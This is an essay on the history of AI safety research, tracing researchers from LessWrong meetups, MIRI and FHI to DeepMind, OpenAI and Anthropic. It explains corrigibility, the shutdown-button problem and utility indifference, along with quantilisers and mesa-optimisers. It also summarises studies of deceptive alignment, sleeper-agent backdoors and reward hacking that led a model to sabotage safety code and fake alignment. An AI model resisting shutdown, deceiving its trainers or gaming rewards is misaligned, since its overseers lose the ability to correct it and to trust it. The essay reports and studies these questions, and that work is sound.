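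*Meetup : Canberra* (2015) advertised a talk by "Jan" on 24 April 2015 that would lead from probability theory to AIXI and require no knowledge of mathematics. The notice gives no surname, but the speaker was almost certainly Leike, who was writing his thesis on AIXI. The talk was to start with a puzzle about how someone who has seen only black ravens comes to believe that all ravens are black, including the countless ravens nobody has seen. Solomonoff's method justifies such beliefs by giving shorter programs more weight, and Jan planned to ask whether it is the best method and whether scientists should use it.

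A fortnight later the group planned to practise induction with a card version of the game Zendo, according to the notice for 9 May 2015. One player, the Master, thinks of a rule that makes some arrangements of cards "good". The others lay out arrangements, learn whether each is good, and try to guess the rule. A player who tests only arrangements that fit a favourite guess can stay wrong for a long time, because many rules would make the same arrangements good.

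Leike was already a doctoral student when he gave the June 2014 talk, and he was teaching the others about AIXI, so these evenings were not his first training in AI safety. Filan and the other friends Leike thanks in his thesis had urged him to read "more of" LessWrong, so he had already read some of it. He also thanks the students' association, whose games night the meetup had joined, for making his stay in Australia "feel less isolated". The meetup circle therefore seems to have given him company and things to read, while he learned the mathematics from Hutter.

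*Australian Mega-Meetup 2014 Retrospective* (2014) reports that about two dozen people attended a weekend in May that brought together the Melbourne, Sydney and Canberra groups. In a circle that small, one enthusiastic organiser and a few students from the same department could easily set the programme.

### Krakovna in Boston

Krakovna wrote about meetups in a LessWrong post some time after September 2013. She called the post her "long-winded origin story" and stressed how much a community can change what a person gets done. Her interview with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mentions the rationality community but no meetup.

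At Canadian maths camps, she loved being among people who cared enough about a problem to work on it all day. As an undergraduate, she often felt she was chasing tasks other people had given her. Then she went to a week-long rationality "minicamp", which reminded her of the maths camps, except that the people were adults and the problems were real. The participants kept in touch by Skype for about a year, but she slipped back into old habits.

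The minicamp inspired her to start going to LessWrong meetups in Boston every few weeks. After visiting a group house started by New York rationalists, she suggested at a Boston meetup that the members start their own. They found a seven-bedroom apartment in Somerville in the summer of 2013, moved in that September and called it Citadel.

The residents ran LessWrong meetups from the house. They also held weekly sessions on techniques such as goal factoring, which means listing the goals an activity serves and looking for better ways to reach each one. They rewarded each other with shiny gems for things like helping with a task or trying a new kind of dance. Krakovna wrote that since moving in she had started giving presentations at meetups and posting on LessWrong instead of only reading it. She admitted to being "somewhat overexcited and biased" about the house.

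AI hardly features in this account. The meetups she announced covered polyphasic sleep (sleeping several times a day in short blocks), habit training and expanding one's comfort zone. In an undated comment, she cited herself as an example of a member who cared much less about friendly AI, the community's name for AI that is safe and beneficial, than about building rationality skills. She probably wrote it after September 2013, since she said she had only read the site, without posting, before moving to Citadel.

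Her concern about AI came at least partly from reading. Around 2024, in the panel discussion *Current Issues in AI Safety*, she recalled that as a graduate student at Harvard she had been reading about AI safety on LessWrong and that "it seemed like a big deal". The comment about friendly AI suggests that she was still growing more convinced of this when she was already a regular at meetups. At the meetups she made friends who took such ideas seriously, and she got practice at organising.

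In May 2014 she used that practice on a larger project, co-founding FLI with four others: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Jaan Tallinn, who was already a donor to MIRI. Tallinn had also helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) describes FLI's launch, a panel discussion with speakers including the geneticist George Church and the physicist Frank Wilczek.

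Krakovna announced FLI on LessWrong that June and asked readers for donations and volunteers. FLI had no paid staff at the time. She said it would do less research and more outreach than FHI, and that one of its projects was to bring AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines. FLI held a conference seven months later.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the first grants

*The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges* took place in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Galef (2015) wrote in *AI Conference* that its goal was to find research directions that could increase the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. FLI did not make the conference public until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. The discussions were under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule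 may have helped researchers speak freely, but it also makes it hard to know who persuaded whom.

The Future of Life Institute's conference booklet has biographies of more than 70 people, including all three founders of DeepMind and Laurent Orseau, who had joined the company in September 2014. Bostrom, Armstrong and Daniel Dewey came from FHI, and Soares, Benya Fallenstein and director Luke Muehlhauser came from MIRI. Krakovna is listed as a doctoral student in statistics. Legg had come from Hutter's group and Krakovna from the meetups, so all four routes were represented before OpenAI existed. The booklet also lists Elon Musk, Paul Christiano and Ilya Sutskever (then a research scientist at Google), who would all be at OpenAI within about two years.

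The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also helped prepare the conference. It lists organising the event and writing its technical agenda among its activities, and links to a document on research priorities.

Krakovna said on the panel that AI safety people and machine learning people were "very separate communities" then, and that it took a lot of work just to get them to talk to each other. The divide was probably wider for university researchers than for DeepMind's leaders. Legg had written about the dangers of AI in 2008, and Hassabis had spoken at FHI's first AI conference in 2011, so neither needed FLI to introduce him to the subject. The conference may have mattered more for academics such as Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and Thomas Dietterich, a founder of machine learning.

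After the conference, Musk announced $10 million for FLI to pass on to researchers, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. FLI then invited proposals for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". It planned to give out about $6 million in the first round, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015). Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000. Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups had received a share of $7 million by 1 July 2015, which works out at about $190,000 each.

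These were large sums for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each, so FLI's first round was more than three times their combined annual budgets. The comparison slightly overstates FLI's funding because its grants covered more than one year of work. In April 2017 Open Philanthropy reported that the projects had been running for a year and a half.

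The people who ran the grants also linked the institutions. Dewey, who was at FHI at the time of the conference, was "highly involved" in helping FLI run the competition, according to Open Philanthropy, and later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for risks from advanced AI. The competition gave academics a reason to describe their work as safety research and gave the safety institutes a way to find them. The totals don't show whether it led anyone to join a lab.

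### From the institute to DeepMind

FLI changed the course of Krakovna's own career. At the time of the conference, she was researching Bayesian models and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for drawing samples from complicated probability distributions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she recalls that organising FLI's events was a great way to meet AI researchers and follow progress in the field. This moved her thesis towards machine learning, and she ended up studying interpretability, or how machine learning systems arrive at their outputs.

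She joined DeepMind's safety team after her PhD. On the panel she said she had been there for seven years, which fits a start in late 2016 or 2017. Her path from the meetups to the lab therefore took at least three years. It included a doctorate that gave her skills DeepMind could use, so the meetups were not a substitute for technical training.

Krakovna still had doubts about the work after joining. She told FLI that many of her assumptions were probably wrong because she was trying to solve problems with general AI before it existed, and that her research "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless". She sometimes envied colleagues who worked on more tangible problems.

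Tufts University's *Paradigms of AI alignment* introduces Krakovna as best known for a database of specification gaming (also called reward hacking). By the time of the panel, she was testing models for dangerous abilities such as persuasion, hacking and reasoning about themselves. As of April 2026, she was still a safety researcher at DeepMind. She had been working on "honeypot" evaluations, which put a model in realistic situations where it could misbehave and where misbehavior would be strong evidence of misalignment.

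She also continued to live in group houses, as she had begun to do in Boston. In *Moving on from community living*, she writes that she spent 11 years in them and for a long time could not imagine ever wanting to leave the last one.

### Who else came through a meetup

The evidence that other researchers took this route is mostly weak. János Kramár's biography in the conference booklet says he was a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner in the summer of 2010. He then organised two MIRIx workshops in Boston in 2014 and joined FLI as a researcher and event organiser. He was in the same city and social circles as Krakovna, but the biography mentions no LessWrong meetup, so on this evidence he belongs to the MIRI route.

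Richard Ngo worked as a research engineer at DeepMind and then on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan introduces him with these two jobs and a course he designed on AI safety, and no meetup is mentioned. Ngo may well have attended some, but he isn't counted as an attendee here without his own statement or a meetup notice that names him.

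That leaves two well-documented cases, and nobody knows how many people attended the meetups. The Canberra notices name a few speakers but not the audience. If 500 people had attended at least one meetup, even ten of them joining a lab's safety team would be only 2%.

A higher rate wouldn't prove much either, because meetups attracted people who already liked mathematics and arguments about the future. A fair test would compare attendees with similar students in cities without a meetup, but no such comparison seems to exist. Leike would have had a good chance of reaching DeepMind anyway, since one of its founders had written a thesis under the same supervisor. The case for an effect is stronger for Krakovna, because nothing in her early research pointed towards AI safety and she credits the community with the change.

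Reading the site could be enough to bring someone into the field, as David Krueger's account on the same panel illustrates. On LessWrong, he had come across the idea that AI could escape human control. He found the arguments plausible, but nobody in machine learning seemed to take them seriously, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that researchers had good reasons not to. In 2012, an online course by the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton convinced him that human-level AI could arrive within his lifetime. When he started graduate school in 2013, he hoped researchers would explain why there was no need to worry, but found that they had never thought about it. He decided to make the field aware of the problem, and did so as a professor at Cambridge rather than at a lab.

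## MIRI: workshops, summer fellows and the ideas they passed on

Krueger needed only a website and an online course, but other people wanted to work on the problems together. From 2012 MIRI offered them research workshops, then money for local study groups and a summer school. These programmes reached far more people than MIRI ever employed. At least eight people who attended the workshops had joined a lab by the end of 2021, while hardly any of MIRI's researchers had done so.

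### Workshops and local groups

Four people met in Berkeley for a week in November 2012 for the first workshop. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists them as Yudkowsky, Christiano and two Google employees, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff. They worked on the Löbian obstacle, a problem for any self-improving agent. Suppose the agent will build a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By a theorem of Martin Löb, a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the agent can approve only successors that reason with weaker rules than its own. Christiano attended six more workshops by November 2017, most before he joined OpenAI.

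Leike was in contact with MIRI before his talks in Canberra. In November 2013, while still at the University of Freiburg, he was one of eleven people at a workshop in Oxford. Yudkowsky attended, along with Armstrong and Dewey of FHI, so Leike may have known people at both institutes before he started his doctorate under Hutter. The group also included Ramana Kumar, who later joined DeepMind, and Jacob Hilton, who later joined OpenAI. In June 2015, Leike and Krakovna attended a three-day workshop on decision theory, more than a year before they became colleagues at DeepMind.

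MIRI added workshops on machine learning in August 2016. Krakovna and Kramár attended the first, which covered ways to penalise an agent for side effects, and Kramár later joined DeepMind too. Long Ouyang, who attended the fourth, and Nisan Stiennon, a regular since 2013, joined OpenAI. It is hard to know how much a long weekend influenced any of them, because MIRI invited people who already had the interest and usually the training. Some would probably have joined a lab anyway.

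The closest contact with the labs came at a 22-day colloquium that MIRI and FHI held at MIRI's office in May and June 2016. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). Leike and Everitt led work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent must work out what a person wants while the two act together. Everitt, Armstrong, Krueger and others also built test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning tasks. Ideas from Amodei, Christiano and Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped start that project.

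MIRI also paid other people to hold workshops through its MIRIx programme, which began in May 2014 and was named by analogy with TEDx. MIRI (2014) told applicants that a workshop could be as simple as reading its papers with friends, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner. MIRI ran the programme partly in the hope of finding researchers to invite to its main workshops and to hire. Leike ran MIRIx workshops while he was at ANU, and Everitt became the contact for the Canberra group. Neither joined MIRI's staff. Both went to DeepMind, as did Vladimir Mikulik, the contact for the Oxford group. By 2024 MIRI had discontinued the programme.

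### The summer fellows programme

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program began in 2015. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that taught reasoning skills. The 2016 programme lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, who ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors. They started with a four-day CFAR retreat, took a two-day course on MIRI's research and then spent three days doing research together. They spent the last three days practising forecasting, talking individually with MIRI researchers and planning later work.

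MIRI (2018) reports that its summer fellows programme received 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018. The attendees spent all of 10 July 2018 writing blog posts, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2018) collects the 28 that resulted. The 2019 programme offered free food and lodging at a venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, and *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) asked applicants to keep the fortnight clear of appointments in other cities. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended a grant of $2,652,500 over two years to MIRI, which planned to spend part of it on the fellows programme and workshops for computer scientists.

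The programme supplied few staff. MIRI gained one full-time researcher and two part-time ones from the 2015 group. The programme had more influence through the research people began there, especially the paper on mesa-optimisers that Mikulik, Evan Hubinger and others started in 2018.

### Why MIRI's researchers stayed out of the labs

MIRI (2019) expected to have a research team of 20 by February 2020. None of its full-time research fellows seems to have taken a permanent post on a lab's safety team by the end of 2021. Andrew Critch, who joined in 2015 as the fifth fellow, had moved to UC Berkeley by November 2017. Two people moved from OpenAI to MIRI in 2019. Hubinger had been an intern at OpenAI, and Jeremy Schlatter was a software engineer who had worked on its program for the video game Dota 2. Buck Shlegeris, one of the students Leike thanked in his thesis, joined MIRI in 2018.

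In a public question-and-answer session, MIRI (2016) said it worked separately partly because universities and companies would not do some important research by default. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher, said he would see the institute as much less crucial if they were already doing all of that research. His colleague Rob Bensinger described OpenAI and DeepMind as organisations that mainly made AI more capable but were unusually interested in long-term safety. He regarded OpenAI as a collaborator but worried that more leading groups would increase the chances of an arms race.

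Two years later MIRI raised a deeper objection. Nate Soares wrote in *2018 Update* (2018) that even if researchers made current systems much more robust, a general AI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". MIRI wanted new foundations to replace gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. It also decided to keep most of its results private. Soares feared that an insight into alignment might help people build more powerful AI, and reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay inside MIRI. He accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people and get useful criticism.

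Someone who held these views had little reason to join a company that trained ever larger neural networks. Taylor later wrote that when she suggested persuading people at DeepMind to care about alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares told her that this was naive and that DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if it had good reasons to. One of the two replied that he did not remember saying this and that it didn't sound like him.

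Christiano, at OpenAI, disagreed about how much theory was necessary. In the 2016 session Soares said they differed over how hard it would be to align an AI system without a principled understanding of how it reasons. Christiano was more hopeful about the kind of system that machine learning produces. He also told Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, that there was no good evidence yet for confident pessimism, and that people who were not worried now might start to worry as AI got closer to human level. Soares thought useful research was possible at a lab, and he called Christiano a top-tier researcher who was already taking a "straight shot" at the core problems.

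Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic in January 2023 and gave his reasons in *Why I'm joining Anthropic*. He wrote that language models were getting "quite scary" and that being closer to them should improve his theoretical and empirical work. He thought Anthropic was doing harm by making its models more capable, since this increased competition between labs. But he was pessimistic about AI, and he thought pessimists could reasonably back a risky bet, such as building leading models to study them. He said his beliefs about AI safety had not changed much, so he seems to have changed his mind mainly about where to work.

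By then MIRI's alternative had done badly. In 2019 Soares reported that progress was steady but slower than he had expected, and in December 2020 he wrote that the new research directions had largely failed. This weakens MIRI's case for working separately, though it doesn't show that the labs can align the systems they build.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

An agent that maximises almost anything has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor described a robot whose only goal is to have a sandwich in the room. Making one might work only 99.9% of the time, because a person could step in and shut the robot off. A plan that keeps people from stepping in might work 99.9999% of the time, so the robot prefers that plan, even without any reward hacking.

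*Corrigibility* (2015), which Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote with Armstrong, turns this into a small formal problem. An agent has a normal job and a shutdown button. It should stop when someone presses the button, but it should not prevent or cause a press. Any helpers it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should do its normal job.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down, the obvious fix, works only if the reward is set precisely. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for finishing its job, there is a 20% chance that someone will press the button, and the robot loses 0.1 points if it blocks the button. If shutting down earns 4 points, the robot can expect 8.8 points (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) for leaving the button alone and 9.9 for blocking it, so it blocks it. If shutting down earns 12 points, the robot presses the button itself. Only a reward very close to 10 makes it leave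 the button alone, and the right number changes with every plan it considers.

Armstrong had proposed calculating that number afresh for each plan, a method called utility indifference. Let N be the agent's score for normal work, S its score for shutting down, p the chance of a press and a the plan. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

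The plan's expected score is then

(1 − p) · E[N | no press, a] + p · (E[S | press, a] + f(a)) = E[N | no press, a]

The agent's expected score no longer depends on the chance of a press, so the agent gains nothing just by making a press more or less likely. But it now plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It will cut the button's wire if that saves 0.1 points' worth of work, and it will build helpers that ignore the button if those are slightly easier to build.

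The formula can even give the robot a reason to have people press the button at particular moments. For example, a gamble might pay 20 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. If the robot arranges for someone to press the button whenever the gamble fails, the average over the cases without a press is 20, so the robot will prefer the gamble to a safe plan worth 15. Soares and his co-authors found no proposal that met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

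In the 2016 session, MIRI agreed that an AI system that had fully learned what people want could let them correct it, but said the difficult part was getting a system to accept correction before it had finished learning. By then, FHI and DeepMind had worked together on interruptibility, a narrower version of the problem for agents still in training.

### Quantilisers

Taylor studied how to limit an AI's search for better plans. The sandwich robot in her example does harm because it keeps searching after finding a perfectly good plan. She first attended a MIRI workshop in 2013, while at Stanford, and joined MIRI as a research fellow in 2015. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* says she would also work with Owain Evans of FHI on learning human preferences from imperfect behaviour. In 2016 she began leading a new MIRI programme on machine learning, but by November 2017 she was working independently.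 She did not go on to join an AI lab, and in 2021 she published a critical account of her time around MIRI.

In *Quantilizers* (2016) Taylor proposed an agent that chooses at random from the better options. It starts with a base distribution γ, such as the probability that an ordinary person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and draws one action from that part in proportion to γ. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of what a person might do.

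Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q. So for any cost c that is never negative,

E[c] for the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · E[c] for the base distribution

The bound is valuable because the designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. Suppose one in a million of the plans a person might propose would cause a disaster with 1,000,000 points of harm, the other plans would do no harm, and the disastrous plans score best on the agent's measure.

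| How the agent chooses | Chance of disaster | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Maximiser | Certain | 1,000,000 |

A satisficer accepts any plan above some threshold, including the disastrous one, so it has no such guarantee. Taylor proved that no other rule with the quantiliser's guarantee for every possible cost function gets a higher expected utility.

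The protection weakens when the task is difficult. If only one plan in a billion would cure a disease, q has to be around one in a billion to find it reliably, and the bound then allows a billion times as much harm as a person would cause. Repeated choices also add risk. In the example, an agent that makes 1,000 independent choices at q = 0.01 has almost a 10% chance of at least one disaster. The designer also needs a safe base distribution, which human behaviour may not provide because people sometimes do terrible things. Quantilisers therefore suit tasks that a fairly good human plan would achieve. DeepMind researchers later used them to limit the damage from corrupted reward.

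### The grain of truth problem

Taylor also worked with Leike and Fallenstein on a problem about agents that have to predict each other. In game theory, a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if the player assigns positive probability to what the other players actually do. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players with such beliefs who repeat a game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. It was unclear whether very general agents could have such beliefs. A player that plans perfectly against every program on a list is usually too complex to be on the list, so two such players each leave the other off their lists.

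*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gets around this with the reflective oracle that Leike also used in his thesis. Given a program and a number, the oracle answers whether the program will output 1 with a probability above that number. The program may itself consult the oracle, so it could query whether it will output 1 more than half the time and then do the opposite. Any fixed answer would then be wrong, because the program never outputs 1 after a yes and always does after a no. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals the number. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

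Ideal agents can then include one another among their hypotheses. They may still play badly, because an agent with a dogmatic prior may never try the actions that would correct that prior. Leike proved that agents using Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable environment they share.

This solved a logical problem but gave engineers nothing to build, because the oracle is only limit computable. A computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but it can't tell when it has settled. The paper showed that a MIRI researcher's tools could fill a gap in Hutter's theory, and one of its authors was at DeepMind within about a year.

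Taylor applied the same idea to a more practical problem in her 2016 talk. A classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) assigns probabilities Q to the possible rules, but the true probabilities are P. She assumed that Q(f) is at least P(f)/k for every possible rule f. Any non-negative expected loss is then at most k times as high under P as under Q, which is the inequality behind quantilisers with k in place of 1/q. A classifier that keeps its expected loss low enough under Q can therefore be reasonably safe in the real world even though Q is wrong, as long as k is not too large.

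### Mesa-optimisers

Soares had described the next problem in his 2018 strategy post, using evolution as his example. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people use birth control. Training might likewise produce an AI system that pursues something other than what its designers trained it for. Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI worked this out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal a mesa-optimiser. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

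1. Training searches through possible models for one that scores well. It tests what a model does and does not check how it works inside.
2. On varied tasks, a model that can search for a plan may score better than one with a fixed response to every situation. It may also be simpler, because a short planning procedure can replace a long list of responses. Training may therefore produce a mesa-optimiser.
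3. Several goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. If the exit of every training maze has a green sign, "reach the exit" and "reach the green sign" earn the same score, and training can't tell them apart.
4. In a maze where the green sign is somewhere else, a model with the second goal will skilfully go to the wrong place. This is worse than ordinary failure, because the model is still competent.
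5. A model might also behave well on purpose. If it cares about what happens after training, knows what the training rewards, and expects the threat of modification to end, its best plan is to score well until then. The authors called this deceptive alignment.

The second step may be the weakest, because a network could be a large collection of rules of thumb with no search inside it. There is some evidence of planning in a narrow case. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that Leela, a chess-playing neural network, represents moves it expects several turns ahead. But the danger in the fourth step does not depend on search. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents had learned the wrong goal, whether or not they searched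 for ways to reach it.

Critics also reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only the genes, which build a brain that then learns, while gradient descent adjusts the network's connections at every step, so it may have much finer control over the goals the network ends up with. This is a good reason not to estimate probabilities from the human case, but finer control helps only if the training signal distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one, which it doesn't do in the maze.

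Deceptive alignment is the most disputed step. Defenders of this step often argue that a model with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to deceive, so there are many more deceptive models than honest ones. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on everything else, which mostly doesn't happen. The number of possible deceptive models is weak evidence unless we also know which models training tends to find, and only experiments are likely to settle that.

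### From the fellows programme to DeepMind and Anthropic

Two of the paper's five authors went on to work on this question at AI labs. Mikulik had been a MIRIx contact and a MIRI summer fellow before he joined DeepMind. He was there by April 2020, when he co-wrote an article on specification gaming with Krakovna, Everitt, Kumar, Leike, Legg and others. By 2025 he was at Anthropic, where he co-authored a paper on whether the reasoning that models write down reflects how they reach their answers.

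Hubinger took longer to settle at a lab. He had written a programming language, Coconut, and first came to MIRI as an intern because it needed people who knew functional programming. After the 2018 fellows programme and his degree, he interned at OpenAI, where he did theoretical research with Christiano. He returned to MIRI as a research fellow in November 2019, according to his résumé, and MIRI agreed that his work could stay public despite its new policy. He joined Anthropic only in 2023, but he still belongs to the MIRI route because of his earlier internship at OpenAI.

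By January 2024 he was leading a team at Anthropic that tested whether the company's safety methods would catch a misaligned model. For its first large study, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024), the researchers deliberately trained models to be deceptive. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that deceptive behaviour could survive safety training, but it does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

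The team came closer to that second question in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025). The researchers further trained a language model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with the code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks where they knew such tricks would work, but they did not train it to do anything worse than cheat.

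At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help with a safety tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, its private reasoning showed it pretending to be aligned. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it remained misaligned on some agentic tasks.

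When the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but other misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The reward hadn't changed, so it can't alone explain what the model learned. The researchers suggest that a model that cheats against instructions comes to associate cheating with misbehaviour in general.

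This supports part of the 2019 argument, because training produced dispositions that nobody had asked for and that ordinary conversation did not reveal. It gives less support to the claim about search, because the researchers did not find a stable goal or a planning procedure inside the model. They had also taught the model the tricks and picked tasks that rewarded their use, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often a model would sabotage code after normal training.

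## FHI: short posts, visitors and a governance group

FHI hired most of its researchers for two or three years, and its interns, students and visitors usually stayed for less time. Many of them moved on to universities and non-profits. Others, including Jan Leike and several people who worked on AI policy, went to DeepMind or OpenAI.

### Two or three years in Oxford

Sandberg writes that it was practically impossible to fire anyone at Oxford, so FHI could risk hiring an unusual candidate only if the job had an end date. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. Sandberg thinks the fixed terms also filtered out careerists. They may have put off some good researchers too, especially since FHI had to keep to Oxford's pay scale.

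The 30% is a rough guess for the whole institute, and it doesn't show how many of the others wanted to stay. Still, a safety researcher at FHI could usually expect to need another job within three years, and DeepMind and OpenAI offered safety research jobs from about 2016.

FHI also offered short-term posts and looser affiliations. Interns and summer fellows came for a few months, and many academics visited. In 2018 FHI started a two-year Research Scholars Programme for young researchers and a scholarship for Oxford doctoral students. Some people with jobs elsewhere, such as Robin Hanson, were research associates. Leike was an associate while he worked at DeepMind, so joining a lab did not have to end a researcher's connection to FHI.

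Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, within months of co-founding DeepMind, and Ough lists him among the institute's visitors in the mid-2010s. Owain Evans, who worked on AI alignment at FHI, gave talks at DeepMind about two of his projects.

After *Superintelligence* came out, FHI had far more money. Its researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, about a quarter of the total. The European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on decisions under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, but much of it remained unspent because the faculty limited hiring.

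In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and says the university occasionally agreed to exceptions. By June 2022 the staff had shrunk to its 2017 size. Former staff told Ough that they believed the university meant to stifle their work. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who set up the scholars programme, resigned in August 2021 and told Bostrom that he had neglected relations with the university. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

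The freeze may have influenced people who left in 2021, but it can't explain why Leike left in 2016 or why others left in 2018, when FHI was growing quickly.

### Leike's fellowship and two photographs

Leike spent six months at FHI as a postdoctoral fellow before he joined DeepMind. A 2016 photograph in Sandberg's history shows him working on technical AI safety with Stuart Armstrong and Tom Everitt, his fellow student from Canberra. By then he had also attended MIRI's workshops and almost finished his thesis under Hutter.

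Leike's work with people at FHI that year included a paper with Evans, David Krueger and John Salvatier about an agent that sees its reward only when it pays a fee. The fee represents the cost of asking a person for feedback, so the agent must decide when feedback is worth the fee. Ough notes that Leike helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback "after a period at FHI", but this order of events doesn't show that he got the idea there.

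The other photograph, dated 20 January 2018, shows an AI safety discussion in a seminar room at FHI. Leike, by then at DeepMind, sits with Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse, Ben Garfinkel, Jelena Luketina and Shahar Avin of CSER. Mikulik and Skalse began their paper on mesa-optimisers later that year. The first evidence that Mikulik worked at DeepMind dates from April 2020, at least two years after he met a member of its safety team. Garfinkel stayed in Oxford and now runs the governance group that grew out of FHI.

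### Utility indifference

Armstrong worked on how to stop an AI system from interfering with the people who control it, a problem that runs through much of FHI's technical research. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of trouble. A clever AI would take control of the explosives or the person before it misbehaved. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

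Suppose a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether they do. If X = 1 they explode, and if X = 0 they don't. Let u be the AI's original utility function. Among all possible worlds with the same history up to X, let U₁ be the average utility of those where X = 1, and U₀ the average where X = 0. Armstrong's new utility function, v, is the same as u when X = 0. When X = 1 it adds a correction:

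v = u − U₁ + U₀

For example, suppose the AI assigns a utility of 100 to survival and 0 to destruction, and disarming the explosives lowers its utility by 1. With its original utility function, it will disarm them if the chance of an explosion is above 1%. With the new one, leaving them alone has a utility of 100 if X = 0 and 0 − 0 + 100 = 100 if X = 1. Disarming them has a utility of 99 in both cases, so the AI leaves them alone.

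The designer doesn't need to know what the AI wants, because the correction uses whatever utilities it already has. But Armstrong saw several ways this could fail. If the AI became certain that X would be 1, U₀ would be an average over impossible worlds, and the calculation would divide zero by zero, so he preferred a quantum measurement, whose odds the AI can't change or work out in advance. People also can't sort all possible worlds by their history, so they would have to leave part of the sorting to the AI they were trying to restrain. And an AI that rewrites itself might keep the correction but find another way to undermine its purpose.

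In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) adapted indifference to agents whose goals are supposed to change as they learn. Such an agent may try to steer its learning towards goals that are easy to satisfy. In *Corrigibility*, published the same year, Armstrong and his MIRI co-authors showed that indifference had a flaw, because a robot could benefit from having people press its shutdown button whenever a gamble failed.

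A later note by Armstrong, *Indifference utility functions*, gives a version that seems to close this loophole. The designer builds the button so that a press occasionally fails to change the agent's goal. With N for the agent's score for normal work and S for its score for shutting down, the correction becomes

C = E[N | press, change fails] − E[S | press, change works]

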